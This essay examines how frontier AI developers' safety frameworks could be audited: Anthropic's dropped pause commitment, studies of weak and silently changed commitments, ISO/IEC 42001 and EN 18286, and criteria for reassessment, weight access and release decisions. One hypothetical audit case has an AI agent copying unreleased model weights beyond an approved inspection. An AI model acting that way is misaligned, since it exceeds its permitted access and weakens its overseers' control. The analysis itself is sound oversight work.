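A fairly definite commitment in a safety framework can be removed before anyone audits it. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Version 2.2, of May 2025, included a more specific promise. If a model in training turned out to be about as capable as one that required a stricter security standard, Anthropic would pause training until that standard was in place.

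Anthropic dropped these commitments in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. It now promises to delay development only if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted unilateral commitments that were "difficult but still achievable in the current environment", and that the industry would have to deal with some risks together. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic expected the retreat from "hard commitments" to upset people but pointed out that the company had always been free to revise the policy. Anthropic had also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

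This defence has some merit. If one company paused, a less careful one might take the lead, and people have little reason to trust a promise that the company expects to break. But people relied on the old promise because it seemed to bind Anthropic even when keeping it would go against the company's interests. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that frameworks of this kind also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

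The change also altered what an auditor could check. Under version 2.2, an auditor could have compared the new model's test scores with the earlier model's and checked whether training stopped, though someone would have had to define "comparable". Under version 3.0, the auditor must establish what Anthropic believed about its competitors. The company can show a dated memo recording that belief, but the auditor can't easily test whether the belief was correct, because the competitors' unreleased models are secret.

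Other parts of the policy became easier to audit. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, covers regular risk reports, how Anthropic selects external reviewers and what access they get. An auditor can check that a report came out and that the reviewers got the specified access. Anthropic might therefore do better in a conformity audit under the new policy than under the old one, even if it trained a model that the old policy would have stopped.

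### Sixty-five criteria and a median of 18 per cent

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, tried to measure how much the frameworks commit companies to. They turned practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power into 65 weighted criteria and scored twelve developers' frameworks against them. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

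A low score may partly reflect how young the field is, since aviation and nuclear power developed their practices over decades. Stelling and colleagues therefore also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve companies on each criterion. The result was 54 per cent, three times the median. This makes it harder for a developer to argue that better commitments are impractical, because a competitor has usually made them.

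The best combined score was 75 per cent for governance, which covers matters such as who makes decisions and who checks them, and only 39 per cent for analysing and evaluating risk. A company can copy a governance structure from a bank, but no long-established method exists for measuring the risk from a new AI model. This supports writing standards on records and decisions before standards on test scores.

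The weakest areas would make auditing difficult. Every developer scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The researchers concluded that vague commitments made it hard to tell whether companies had kept them.

These scores measure what the documents contain, so a company may be more careful than its framework suggests, or may ignore it. The researchers checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and acknowledge that the scoring involved subjective judgment. They published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can dispute any of them. The study predates the 2026 revisions, so Anthropic's 34 per cent is for a version that still contained the pause.

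### Changes that the developers did not point out

Zhu collected every public version he could find of the twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. He counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, trigger, responsible party, strength, disclosure or consequence. He then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn of the change.

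| Earlier commitment | Later version | The company's account | Zhu's classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta will not release a high-risk model | Meta may release it if safeguards reduce the risk enough | The changelog describes the change | Announced |
| Google DeepMind's threshold is AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | "Substantially accelerating from historical rates" | The announcement reports that the company "sharpened" its definitions | Partially announced |
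| OpenAI will "continue to enable external research and government access" | Outside evaluation is at OpenAI's discretion | None of the twelve changelog items mentions it | Silent |
| Anthropic will keep a list of further capabilities that may need stronger safeguards | No such commitment | No mention | Silent |

Eight of the twelve pairs came with an account of the revision, and those eight pairs contained 392 material changes. The accounts omitted 30 per cent of these changes entirely, and 64 per cent were either omitted or only partially announced. The other four pairs were all from xAI, which published no account of any revision.

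Across all twelve pairs, 75 per cent of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. That figure excludes 173 new commitments. If they count as improvements, the share of material changes that weakened something falls to about 48 per cent. The first figure is more useful to an auditor checking an old promise, while someone judging a framework as a whole should also consider what the company added.

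On the strict measure, the companies were silent about 70 per cent of weakened commitments and 52 per cent of strengthened ones. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33 and 30 per cent. The companies omitted weakenings from their accounts only slightly more often than strengthenings, but they were more likely to describe weakenings vaguely. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide the weakenings.

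The study's main weakness is that AI models did much of the coding. Claude models from Anthropic, one of the developers in the study, did the first pass and all the reliability checks. Zhu made the final decisions, and no other person coded the changes independently. The models agreed closely on which changes were material but much less on whether a company had announced them. On that question, agreement between two further Claude models and Zhu's codes fell below the usual threshold for even tentative conclusions.

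The strict figure seems more dependable than the lenient one. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 per cent, but the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 per cent. The strict rate also depends on the unit of counting, and drops to 49 per cent if an account has to mention only one change in each section of a framework. Even on the lowest of these estimates, a reader of the changelog would miss a substantial number of changes. Anyone can check the quoted examples against the published texts.

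California's act took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires companies to justify a material modification to their frameworks within 30 days. Illinois has copied that rule. On the strict measure, 60 per cent of changes were silent in revisions before that date and 67 per cent in revisions after it, though eight pairs are too few to tell whether the law had any effect. A company can explain why its framework changed without listing every commitment it altered. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list each material change and its direction.

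Anthropic already goes further than the others by publishing redlines, marked-up copies that show every edit. According to its list of versions, it has published them for most of its recent revisions but not for version 3.0, the largest. A redline does not identify which edits matter, but it lets an auditor see every edit and judge which ones do.

The number of versions alone complicates an annual audit. Anthropic began 2026 with version 2.2 and had issued five more by 8 July. An auditor checking that year's conduct would need all six texts to match each decision to the version in force that day. Anthropic has kept those six available, but it has withdrawn three earlier versions of its Frontier Compliance Framework from the website that hosted them. An Illinois auditor could ask to see the withdrawn texts, but members of the public could not, because the Act does not require a developer to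 keep superseded frameworks online.

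## Whether ISO/IEC 42001 and European standards can serve as audit criteria

Illinois requires an auditor to assess a developer's internal controls but names no framework for judging them. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an obvious candidate. This international standard covers AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. Independent bodies already certify companies against it. However, the European Commission found it unsuitable for a similar purpose under the EU's AI Act and asked for a new standard.

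### Inside ISO/IEC 42001

Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI can adopt ISO/IEC 42001, whether it is a frontier developer or a bank with a chatbot. The requirements are set out in seven clauses, which follow the same outline as ISO's other management standards. The last column applies them to a hypothetical developer worried that its model could help somebody make a biological weapon.

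| Clause | What the company must do | At the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Decide which activities and AI systems the management system covers | Include model training, or only the chatbot it sells |
| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities | Name the executive who answers for weapons risk |
| 6. Planning | Set risk criteria, plan how to assess risks and effects on people, choose controls | Decide how much help from the model would be unacceptable |
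| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and documents | Hire biologists and keep test records |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the assessments and controls | Test the model and install filters |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Measure results, audit the system internally and review it | Check whether staff ran the planned tests |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and deal with their causes | Find out why somebody skipped a test |

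An annex to ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls under nine headings, such as data, the life cycle of an AI system, and relations with suppliers and customers. One control is to define and document how the company tests its AI systems. A company doesn't have to adopt all 38. It chooses its controls, checks them against the annex for omissions, and then writes a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies what the company included and left out. This is probably the most useful document for an auditor, because it records what a particular company said it would do under a standard written for everybody.

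The company must also have impartial internal auditors check, at planned intervals, whether its management system meets both the standard and the company's own rules. Senior managers must then review the results and decide what to change. These requirements would fill a gap, since most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored received no points for internal audit.

Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. One developer might treat any measurable help to a would-be weapon maker as unacceptable, while another might object only if the model doubled the person's chance of success. Both could be certified, provided each wrote down its criteria and followed them.

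### What a certificate says

ISO writes standards but leaves certification to separate bodies. National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain, assess whether those certification bodies are competent. A firm without accreditation can also sell certificates, so a reader should check who accredited the issuer. An accredited body normally examines the company's documents, then whether its management system works in practice. It returns every year for a smaller audit and repeats the full one after three years.

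ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds rules for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, including what their auditors must know about AI and how they calculate the time an audit needs. It relates to ISO/IEC 42001 roughly as GAAS does to GAAP. It should improve the audits, but it doesn't add to what the company has to achieve.

A certificate means that a company's management system, within a stated scope, met the standard when the auditors examined it, not that any model is safe. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an accredited certificate from the audit firm Schellman. Microsoft has certificates for named products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot. The scope matters because a certificate for an office assistant need not cover the people who trained the underlying model or decided it was safe to release.

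### One requirement and one commitment

The table applies the IAASB's five tests to the internal audit requirement in ISO/IEC 42001 and to OpenAI's commitment on remaining risk, which depends on whether the company's measures "sufficiently minimize risk".

| Test | Internal audits at planned intervals | Measures that "sufficiently minimize risk" |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Weak for somebody who wants to know whether a model is safe | Strong |
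| Completeness | Says nothing about how dangerous the model is | Gives no figure for acceptable risk |
| Reliability | Good: two auditors can compare the schedule with the audit reports | Poor: two experts may disagree about what is sufficient |
| Neutrality | Mixed: an international committee wrote the rule, but the company picks the interval | Poor: the company decides what is sufficient |
| Understandability | Good | Doubtful: readers may imagine different levels of risk |

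An outsider can check from records whether a company conforms to the internal audit requirement. OpenAI's commitment concerns adequacy, which is what most people want to know about, but an auditor can't determine adequacy from the published wording. Even if OpenAI's internal auditors checked a release against the company's own rules, as ISO/IEC 42001 would require, they would still have to decide what "sufficiently" means.

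### The European route

The AI Act classes some AI systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, as high-risk because they could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act states its requirements for these systems broadly and leaves the detail to harmonised standards. A company that follows a standard cited in the Official Journal gains a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as shifting the burden of proof to the authorities, who must then show that the company has not complied.

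The Act's *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* (2024) applies the presumption of conformity only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". Each cited standard therefore comes with an annex that matches its clauses to the legal text. A company that followed only a record-keeping standard would gain no presumption about its cybersecurity.

In May 2023 the Commission formally asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, cybersecurity and quality management. The work went to Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which the two bodies had set up in 2021. The committee could adopt international standards where they fitted, but in some important cases it decided that they didn't. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reports that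 JTC 21 declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and IEC, citing the specific European context. JTC 21 also began its own quality management standard.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The European Commission says that ISO/IEC 42001's "goals and definitions are not aligned" with what the Act requires, although the standard seems at first to describe such a system.

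JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief by staff of the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives fuller reasons, though as its authors' own views. Existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, whereas the Act protects the people the AI affects. Suppose a company's software for sorting job applicants unfairly rejects disabled people. Judging by its own objectives, the company might accept the risk if the likely losses from lawsuits and departing customers were small. Under the Act, the harm to the applicants counts even if it never costs the company anything.

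The other main objection is that the international standards apply to the organisation while the Act regulates the product, and a well-run company can still sell a bad product. The JRC wanted the new standard to cover everything in Article 17 and to follow each AI system from its conception until after its sale.

This contrast is slightly overstated for ISO/IEC 42001, which does require companies to assess the effects of their AI systems on individuals and societies. It leaves them more freedom than the Act does to decide what to do about the results. The JRC also thought some of ISO/IEC 42001's clauses were good enough for the new standard to refer to. An earlier JRC study, *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela et al., 2023), found gaps in the international standards but noted that European drafters already planned to fill many of them.

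### The position in December 2026

JTC 21 had a full draft of its quality management standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), by October 2025. The final version, EN 18286, followed on 12 July 2026, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. The standard covers one of the ten areas, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates its effect in claiming that "This standard changes everything".

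However, it is the first AI Act standard the Commission has cited in the Official Journal. The citation took effect on 14 October 2026, and *Horizon Scanner* (2026), by the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, confirms that providers who apply the standard will benefit from a presumption of conformity with Article 17.

| Subject | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | Published and cited |
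| Risk management (prEN 18228) | Listed as in development after EN 18286 came out |
| Trustworthiness framework, part 1 (prEN 18229-1) | Listed as in development after EN 18286 came out |
| Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring | Apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned |
| Duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts | Apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned |

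Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 published standards from JTC 21 and 35 in development. The count of 18 overstates the progress, because it includes technical reports and a standard on the competence of AI ethicists.

Legislators moved the dates through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, and gave the late standards as one reason. A Council of the EU paper attributes the delay partly to the time needed to reach consensus and partly to the many experts on the committee who had never drafted a standard before joining. The JRC adds that members struggled even to agree on what the new projects should cover.

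The new dates are fixed, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to expect another extension if the remaining standards are late. EN 18286 took three months from adoption to citation, so a risk management standard adopted in August 2027 could be cited before the December deadline, but companies would then have only a few weeks to apply it.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that an AI standard may skip its formal vote if national members approve it at the enquiry stage. The committee then deals with their comments in the next version. The two bodies call this exceptional and temporary. But it weakens auditors' usual reason for presuming that a recognised body's criteria are suitable, because someone could point out a vague or lenient requirement during the enquiry and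 still see it published unchanged.

Outsiders also need to be able to see what the committee is doing. According to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho raised this with the Commission in November. These concerns don't make EN 18286 unsuitable, but they give an auditor more reason than usual to read its requirements critically.

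The later standards may not contain many numbers either. The JRC doubts that a general standard could set accuracy thresholds for every high-risk system, and expects such a standard to specify how a provider chooses a threshold, justifies it and tests against it. An auditor could check whether the provider had followed these steps, but experts on the particular system would still have to judge whether, say, 95 per cent accuracy is enough.

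### Frontier models fall under different rules

These standards mostly do not cover the risks that safety frameworks address. The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and stricter rules for those with systemic risk. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold.

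Suppose a software company builds its tool for sorting job applicants on a frontier model. The tool is a high-risk system, so the company needs a quality management system and can use EN 18286. The model's developer has different duties, including assessing whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe. The JRC says the Commission's request for standards excluded those duties, although the resulting standards should work for high-risk systems that contain a general-purpose model.

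Article 40 would allow a harmonised standard for general-purpose models, with the same presumption of conformity. Until one exists, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a partial substitute. Independent experts drafted the Code, which was published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter contains ten commitments for developers of models with systemic risk, including one to write and follow a safety framework. Developers that sign the Code can rely on it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, while those that don't must demonstrate compliance in some other way.

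Signing is voluntary and gives a developer less protection than following a harmonised standard, because only standards carry the presumption of conformity, according to the European Commission. But the underlying duties are compulsory. They have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

### Two measures from the Code

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines Commitment 8, which covers who manages systemic risk inside a company. Measure 8.1 requires the developer to assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and to describe these responsibilities in its safety framework. A board committee might oversee the risk, an executive own it, a risk officer monitor it, and an internal auditor check the others' work.

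An auditor can check most of this. The auditor can read the framework to see whether it describes all four roles, and appointment letters and minutes can show whether the people named do the work. It is harder to establish whether they have enough authority. Even the assignment of roles evidently needed explaining. The report concentrates on Measure 8.1, which covers it, because "the need for clarification is greatest here". It interprets the measure from its wording, context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with a detailed checklist. Two auditors using that checklist should agree more often than two who have only the Code.

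The report came out 15 months after the Code. The NRC's criteria for operating limits had needed similar clarification.

Measure 8.3 requires developers to promote a healthy risk culture, so that the people responsible take "a reasoned and balanced approach to risk". As an audit criterion, this is almost as vague as "adequately maintained". An auditor could look for staff surveys, training records and a protected channel for complaints, but a company could have all three and still ignore its most worried engineers. A better test might be how managers handled staff objections to several past decisions, though experienced reviewers might disagree about whether they handled them well.

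Measure 8.2, on resources, falls between these two. An auditor can count the staff, money and computing power that a safety team received, but somebody still has to decide whether the amounts were appropriate.

### What frameworks and risk standards each leave out

A developer could also try to improve its safety framework by borrowing from risk management standards. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with several of these standards. The main ones are ISO 31000, which covers risk management in general, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies it to AI. The paper sets aside ISO/IEC 42001, a management system standard, because risk management is only one part of a management system.

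They found that the frameworks are more concrete about frontier AI than the standards are. A framework names particular dangers and specifies capability thresholds that trigger safeguards. Some frameworks also provide for reporting serious incidents, which neither ISO 31000 nor ISO/IEC 23894 explicitly addresses. Some provide for testing by outsiders, which rarely appears in the standards.

The standards are better at making a company explain its risk decisions. They call for reasons behind the choice of risk criteria and a clear link between test results and the likelihood and severity of harm. The frameworks often leave this out. A developer might say that a model triggers new safeguards when it can help a novice with a certain laboratory task, without explaining how much likelier an attack then becomes or why the threshold isn't lower. The standards also stress that the people managing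 risk must have enough resources, a point on which most frameworks are unclear.

Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the two. A future standard for frontier AI would link each threshold to likelihood and severity, and would specify in advance the possible responses to a bad result, such as strengthening safeguards, halting development or withholding release. It would also require developers to assess the risk that remains after safeguards. An auditor could then compare a company's decision with the options it had set out beforehand.

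The comparison is limited to five frameworks, all from before the 2026 revisions, and to what documents contain rather than what companies do. Several of the researchers work for organisations that develop or promote standards, so they may have been readier than others to see a standard as the remedy. A practical obstacle is that ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 give guidance instead of binding requirements. The JRC points out that a document containing only guidance cannot support a presumption of conformity, so somebody would have to rewrite the useful parts as requirements, and ISO normally reviews its standards only every five years.

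### Building on these standards

The best argument for using ISO/IEC 42001 or EN 18286 as audit criteria is that much of the system for auditing against them already exists. Certification bodies know how to test a management system, and accreditation bodies know how to supervise the certifiers. *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), from the British standards body BSI, describes EN 18286 as written primarily, but not only, for providers of high-risk systems, so a frontier developer can adopt it voluntarily. The standards' requirements for records and internal audits should also outlast the current AI tests.

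The standards would also make developers write down how much risk they accept, which is one of the weakest points in the frameworks. A certification body applying ISO/IEC 42001 should ask for risk criteria and refuse a certificate if the developer has none. The criteria might be too lenient, but an outside expert could then criticise them.

The argument against using these standards as audit criteria is that they certify only process. A company with a dangerously high threshold, good records and regular management reviews could pass every audit, and the public might take the certificate as evidence that its models were safe. Workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001 have lower injury rates, which is some evidence that process standards can improve results. But workplace injuries are common enough to give managers constant feedback about whether their system works, whereas an AI developer may get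 no such feedback about a catastrophe until it happens.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different parts of an audit. For the Illinois assessment of internal controls, ISO/IEC 42001 would be much better than no framework. An auditor would need to convert it into control objectives specific to the developer, as ICAEW recommends for ISO/IEC 27001, and should check that the scope includes model training and release decisions. The Code of Practice is closer to the subject and could supply some of those objectives. An auditor cannot use either document to determine whether a capability threshold is low enough, and one who relies on them should state this limitation in the report.

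## Turning a safety framework commitment into a checkable criterion

To test a developer against its own framework, an auditor has to settle what would count as keeping each promise in it. It is better if the developer does this before the period under audit begins, because it can hardly follow a definition written a year later, and an auditor who writes the definitions will be reluctant to find fault with them.

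### Eight steps

1. Isolate the commitment. One sentence may contain several promises, and each needs its own criterion.
2. Name who must act, what triggers the duty, what the person must do and by when.
3. Define any word that two honest readers could take differently.
4. Specify the evidence and who keeps it, preferably not the person whose conduct it records.
5. Set the test the auditor will perform, including how many cases to examine.
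6. Say what counts as a deviation, and decide in advance which deviations are serious.
7. Record the reason for every limit, as the bases do for a nuclear plant.
8. State what remains a matter of judgment, and whose.

The third step might have narrowed a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog's claim that the release broke California's AI safety law because OpenAI had left out safeguards promised in its framework. The two sides disagreed about the framework's phrase "in conjunction with". Critics thought any model with high cyber capability needed the safeguards, while OpenAI thought such a model needed them only if it could also act autonomously over long periods, which the company believed this model could not do. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode accused OpenAI of refusing to admit that it hadn't followed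 its plan.

A definition would have settled whether autonomy mattered but not whether the model had it, because OpenAI acknowledges that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on proxies. The criterion would also have needed to name those proxies and the scores that counted.

### When a changed model needs a new assessment

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) commits the company to assessing a new frontier model for dangerous capabilities before its first external release. A later version of the model needs another assessment only if "the model has meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and Google believes the increase could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks.

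An auditor can't apply "meaningful" or "material" without a scale, and the second condition depends on what Google believes. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the document, considers it an improvement on the previous version but criticises its reliance on internal judgment. A checkable version might read as follows, with illustrative figures:

> Before the company releases a new version externally, the head of model evaluation shall run the listed benchmarks on it with the settings on file. The company shall complete a full assessment before the release if the new version fails at least 20 per cent fewer tasks on any benchmark than the last fully assessed version did, or if the last full assessment is more than 180 days old.

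The criterion counts failures because a model that improves from 90 to 95 per cent gains only five points but halves its failures. It compares each version with the last fully assessed one, as Google's text already does. Otherwise a company could avoid the trigger by releasing many small updates. If three updates in a row each remove a tenth of the remaining failures, the third version fails 27 per cent fewer tasks than the assessed one (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73), so it needs a full assessment.

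The evidence would be the settings file, the raw scores, the assessment and the release record, all dated and held by staff outside the team that builds the model. The auditor would check every version, since few come out in a year. Suppose the last assessed version failed 40 of 100 tasks.

| Case | Facts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Passing | The new version fails 36 tasks, 10 per cent fewer, and comes out 120 days after the last assessment | No full assessment was due |
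| Failing | The new version fails 30 tasks, 25 per cent fewer; the company releases it on 10 March and finishes the assessment on 14 March | The assessment came four days too late |
| Disputed | The new version fails 34 tasks with the settings on file, but 28 with new supporting software that the company launches the same day | The wording and the purpose point in different directions |

In the disputed case, one auditor would follow the text and pass the company. Another would object that customers get the model with stronger software than the test used, and could point out that Google aims to test its models with appropriate supporting software. The company should record an answer and then amend the criterion, much as ASME does with its boiler code. The amended text could require testing with the strongest software that the company will supply on release day.

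The severity of a late assessment should not depend on what the assessment finds. A company that releases a model before checking it has taken the risk even if the model turns out to be harmless, so the four-day delay is serious. A missing entry in the settings file would be minor if other records showed which settings the testers had used.

The developer would still have to justify the figure of 20 per cent, perhaps by showing that none of its past models had gained a dangerous ability after a smaller improvement. Whether the listed benchmarks track dangerous abilities at all would also be a matter of judgment. A version trained on extra biology papers might gain a dangerous ability without getting better at coding and mathematics. Google's second condition could help if it required an assessment whenever somebody at the company saw a reason for concern, but never excused one required under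 the 20 per cent threshold. The company would then do some unnecessary assessments, for instance after a large improvement in translation.

### Who may open the model weights

OpenAI says it protects unreleased weights partly through "access controls (e.g., multi-factor authentication, multi-party approval, and detailed logging)". Because of the "e.g.", the company could drop multi-party approval and still comply. Anthropic has described that control more exactly. Nobody has permanent access, and an employee who needs it must ask a coworker for a limited period and give a business reason. With a few details added, this becomes a criterion:

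> No account may read or copy unreleased model weights unless a second authorised employee has first approved a written request. The request must state the reason, list the files and set an end time no more than 12 hours away.

The evidence is the storage system's log and the approval records, kept by security staff who cannot open the weights themselves. The auditor should start from the log and look for an approval to match each access, because starting from the approvals would miss anyone who accessed the weights without requesting approval.

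| Case | Facts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Passing | A colleague approves the request at 9:10, and the engineer has the files open from 9:15 until the end time of 17:00 | Complies |
| Failing | The engineer opens the files at 9:15, and the colleague approves at 9:40 | Approval came too late |
| Disputed | An engineer has approval to inspect the weights; an AI agent working under her account copies them to another company server | The request did not mention copying or the agent |

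One auditor might accept the disputed copy because the colleague's account had approval for those files, while another might object that she agreed only to an inspection. The company could prevent a repeat by giving agents their own accounts and requiring each request to state whether it covers copying and where the copies would go.

A late approval for genuine work would be an ordinary deviation, but access without any approval should count as serious, whatever the motive. The auditor would also need to judge whether colleagues really reviewed requests before approving them, since someone who approved 200 a day, each within seconds, would still pass the written test. A company shouldn't depend on this control alone. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes combining approval by two people with limits on data leaving the company's systems, which would slow down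 a thief who had got around the approvals.

Developers may object, with reason, that showing such logs to outsiders creates a new way for secrets to leak. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. But the auditor needs only the log, not the model's weights. The company can replace employees' names with codes, have the auditor work on its premises and record every file the auditor opens.

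### Fifty-nine accesses and eight releases

Suppose the log contains 20,000 accesses in a year and the auditor picks some at random. If a share p of all accesses lacked proper approval, the chance that any one pick is in order is 1 − p, and the chance that all n picks are in order is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor wants a sample large enough that, if 5 per cent or more of the accesses were improper, a clean result would come up no more than 5 per cent of the time:

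**0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4**

The auditor therefore needs 59 items. If none has a deviation, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that the deviation rate is below 5 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent with the same confidence would take 299 items, again with no deviations. To reach the 5 per cent conclusion even after finding one deviation, the auditor would need to plan for 93 items.

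That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a rate just under 5 per cent would mean almost 1,000 improper accesses out of 20,000, and a thief needs only one. A sample of 59 has about a 0.3 per cent chance of including any particular access. To check the timing of approvals, the auditor should have a computer compare every access with its approval. Sampling is more useful for checks that a person has to do, such as reading a request and finding out whether the engineer did the job it describes.

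An auditor has to examine every release decision rather than a sample, because a developer may make only eight in a year. If one of the eight broke the rules, an auditor who examined four at random would have an even chance of missing it, and one who examined seven would still miss it one time in eight. Each decision also concerns a different model, so seven sound decisions are weak evidence about the eighth.

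### Why "sufficient" resists rewriting

OpenAI weighs a model's remaining risk "in light of the sufficiency of implemented safeguards". Some of the eight steps can be applied to this phrase. A criterion can specify who decides and require a decision before release with a written justification, but "sufficiency" is hard to define.

A company could make a safety commitment checkable by setting a number, for example requiring its filters to block 99 per cent of 1,000 prohibited requests. Filters that block 995 would pass, but an attacker will keep rewording a request until one gets through and may then tell others how. The company could also train its filters on the test requests. An outside tester could prevent that by keeping the requests secret and replacing them regularly, but a test with requests written in advance would still be weak evidence of how well the filters stop attackers who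 adapt.

Whether safeguards are enough also depends on circumstances outside the company. Google considers what other public models can do and how well protected they are, reasoning that its own release adds little risk if similar models are already available with few safeguards. Filters that were sufficient might therefore become insufficient after competitors tighten theirs. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

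| Response | What the reader gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed-upon procedures | Findings, such as "the filters blocked 995 of 1,000 requests" | The reader must decide whether that is enough |
| A structured safety argument judged by experts | The developer's case, and the experts' opinion of it | The experts may disagree or see too little |
| A numerical risk limit | An estimate to compare with a fixed maximum | Much of the estimate may be guesswork |

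Agreed-upon procedures are the most repeatable of the three. A specialist at an insurer or regulator could use the findings, but they would not help most members of the public.

A numerical limit would still depend on the developer's judgment. OpenAI already specifies a level of harm, since its definition of systemic risk includes a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Suppose a regulator added a maximum probability of 1 in 10,000 a year. Nobody could verify this from experience, because the sampling formula requires about 30,000 years without an incident for 95 per cent confidence that the rate is lower. The developer would have to calculate the risk instead. It might expect ten serious attempts a year, a 1 per cent chance that each gets past the safeguards, and a 1 per cent chance that an attempt that gets past them causes a disaster.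 That gives 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit. If the developer lowers its guess about the safeguards to 0.1 per cent, it meets the limit exactly. The calculation is still worth publishing because critics can see which guess matters most.

Experts have already judged a safety argument of this kind. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on non-public material from the company, concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. The risk could be very low even if the argument for it is weak, but the review gave readers an independent opinion on whether the argument was adequate, which a compliance audit could not.

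Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic asks external reviewers to assess its reasoning, state any disagreements and comment on its redactions, normally within 30 days. A reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic and should not depend entirely on companies like it for income. However, Anthropic must obtain a review only when its report covers a model capable of automating AI research and has significant redactions, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of its governing bodies, asks for one. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy still decide whether the assessment is adequate.

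Expert review of a safety argument seems the best of the three responses for a release decision, because it addresses adequacy directly. Agreed-upon procedures can check the argument's facts, and a risk estimate can expose its assumptions.

### Designs for a compliance review

Homewood and colleagues have worked out the most detailed options for checking whether a developer follows its framework, leaving aside whether the framework is good enough. They group these options into three packages.

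| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm (KPMG, EY, PwC or Deloitte) | The same, with an AI evaluation firm | The same, with domain experts |
| Information | Organisation charts, board minutes and similar documents | Also process records and staff interviews | Also daily operations and technical systems |
| Method | The framework as written | A light set of controls | A comprehensive set of controls |
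| Disclosure | An announcement that the review took place | The overall result in public, a summary for key outsiders | A public summary, detailed results for key outsiders |
| Response to noncompliance | No delay to any action | Delay certain actions until the company complies in a few key areas | Delay certain actions until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | Ad hoc | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

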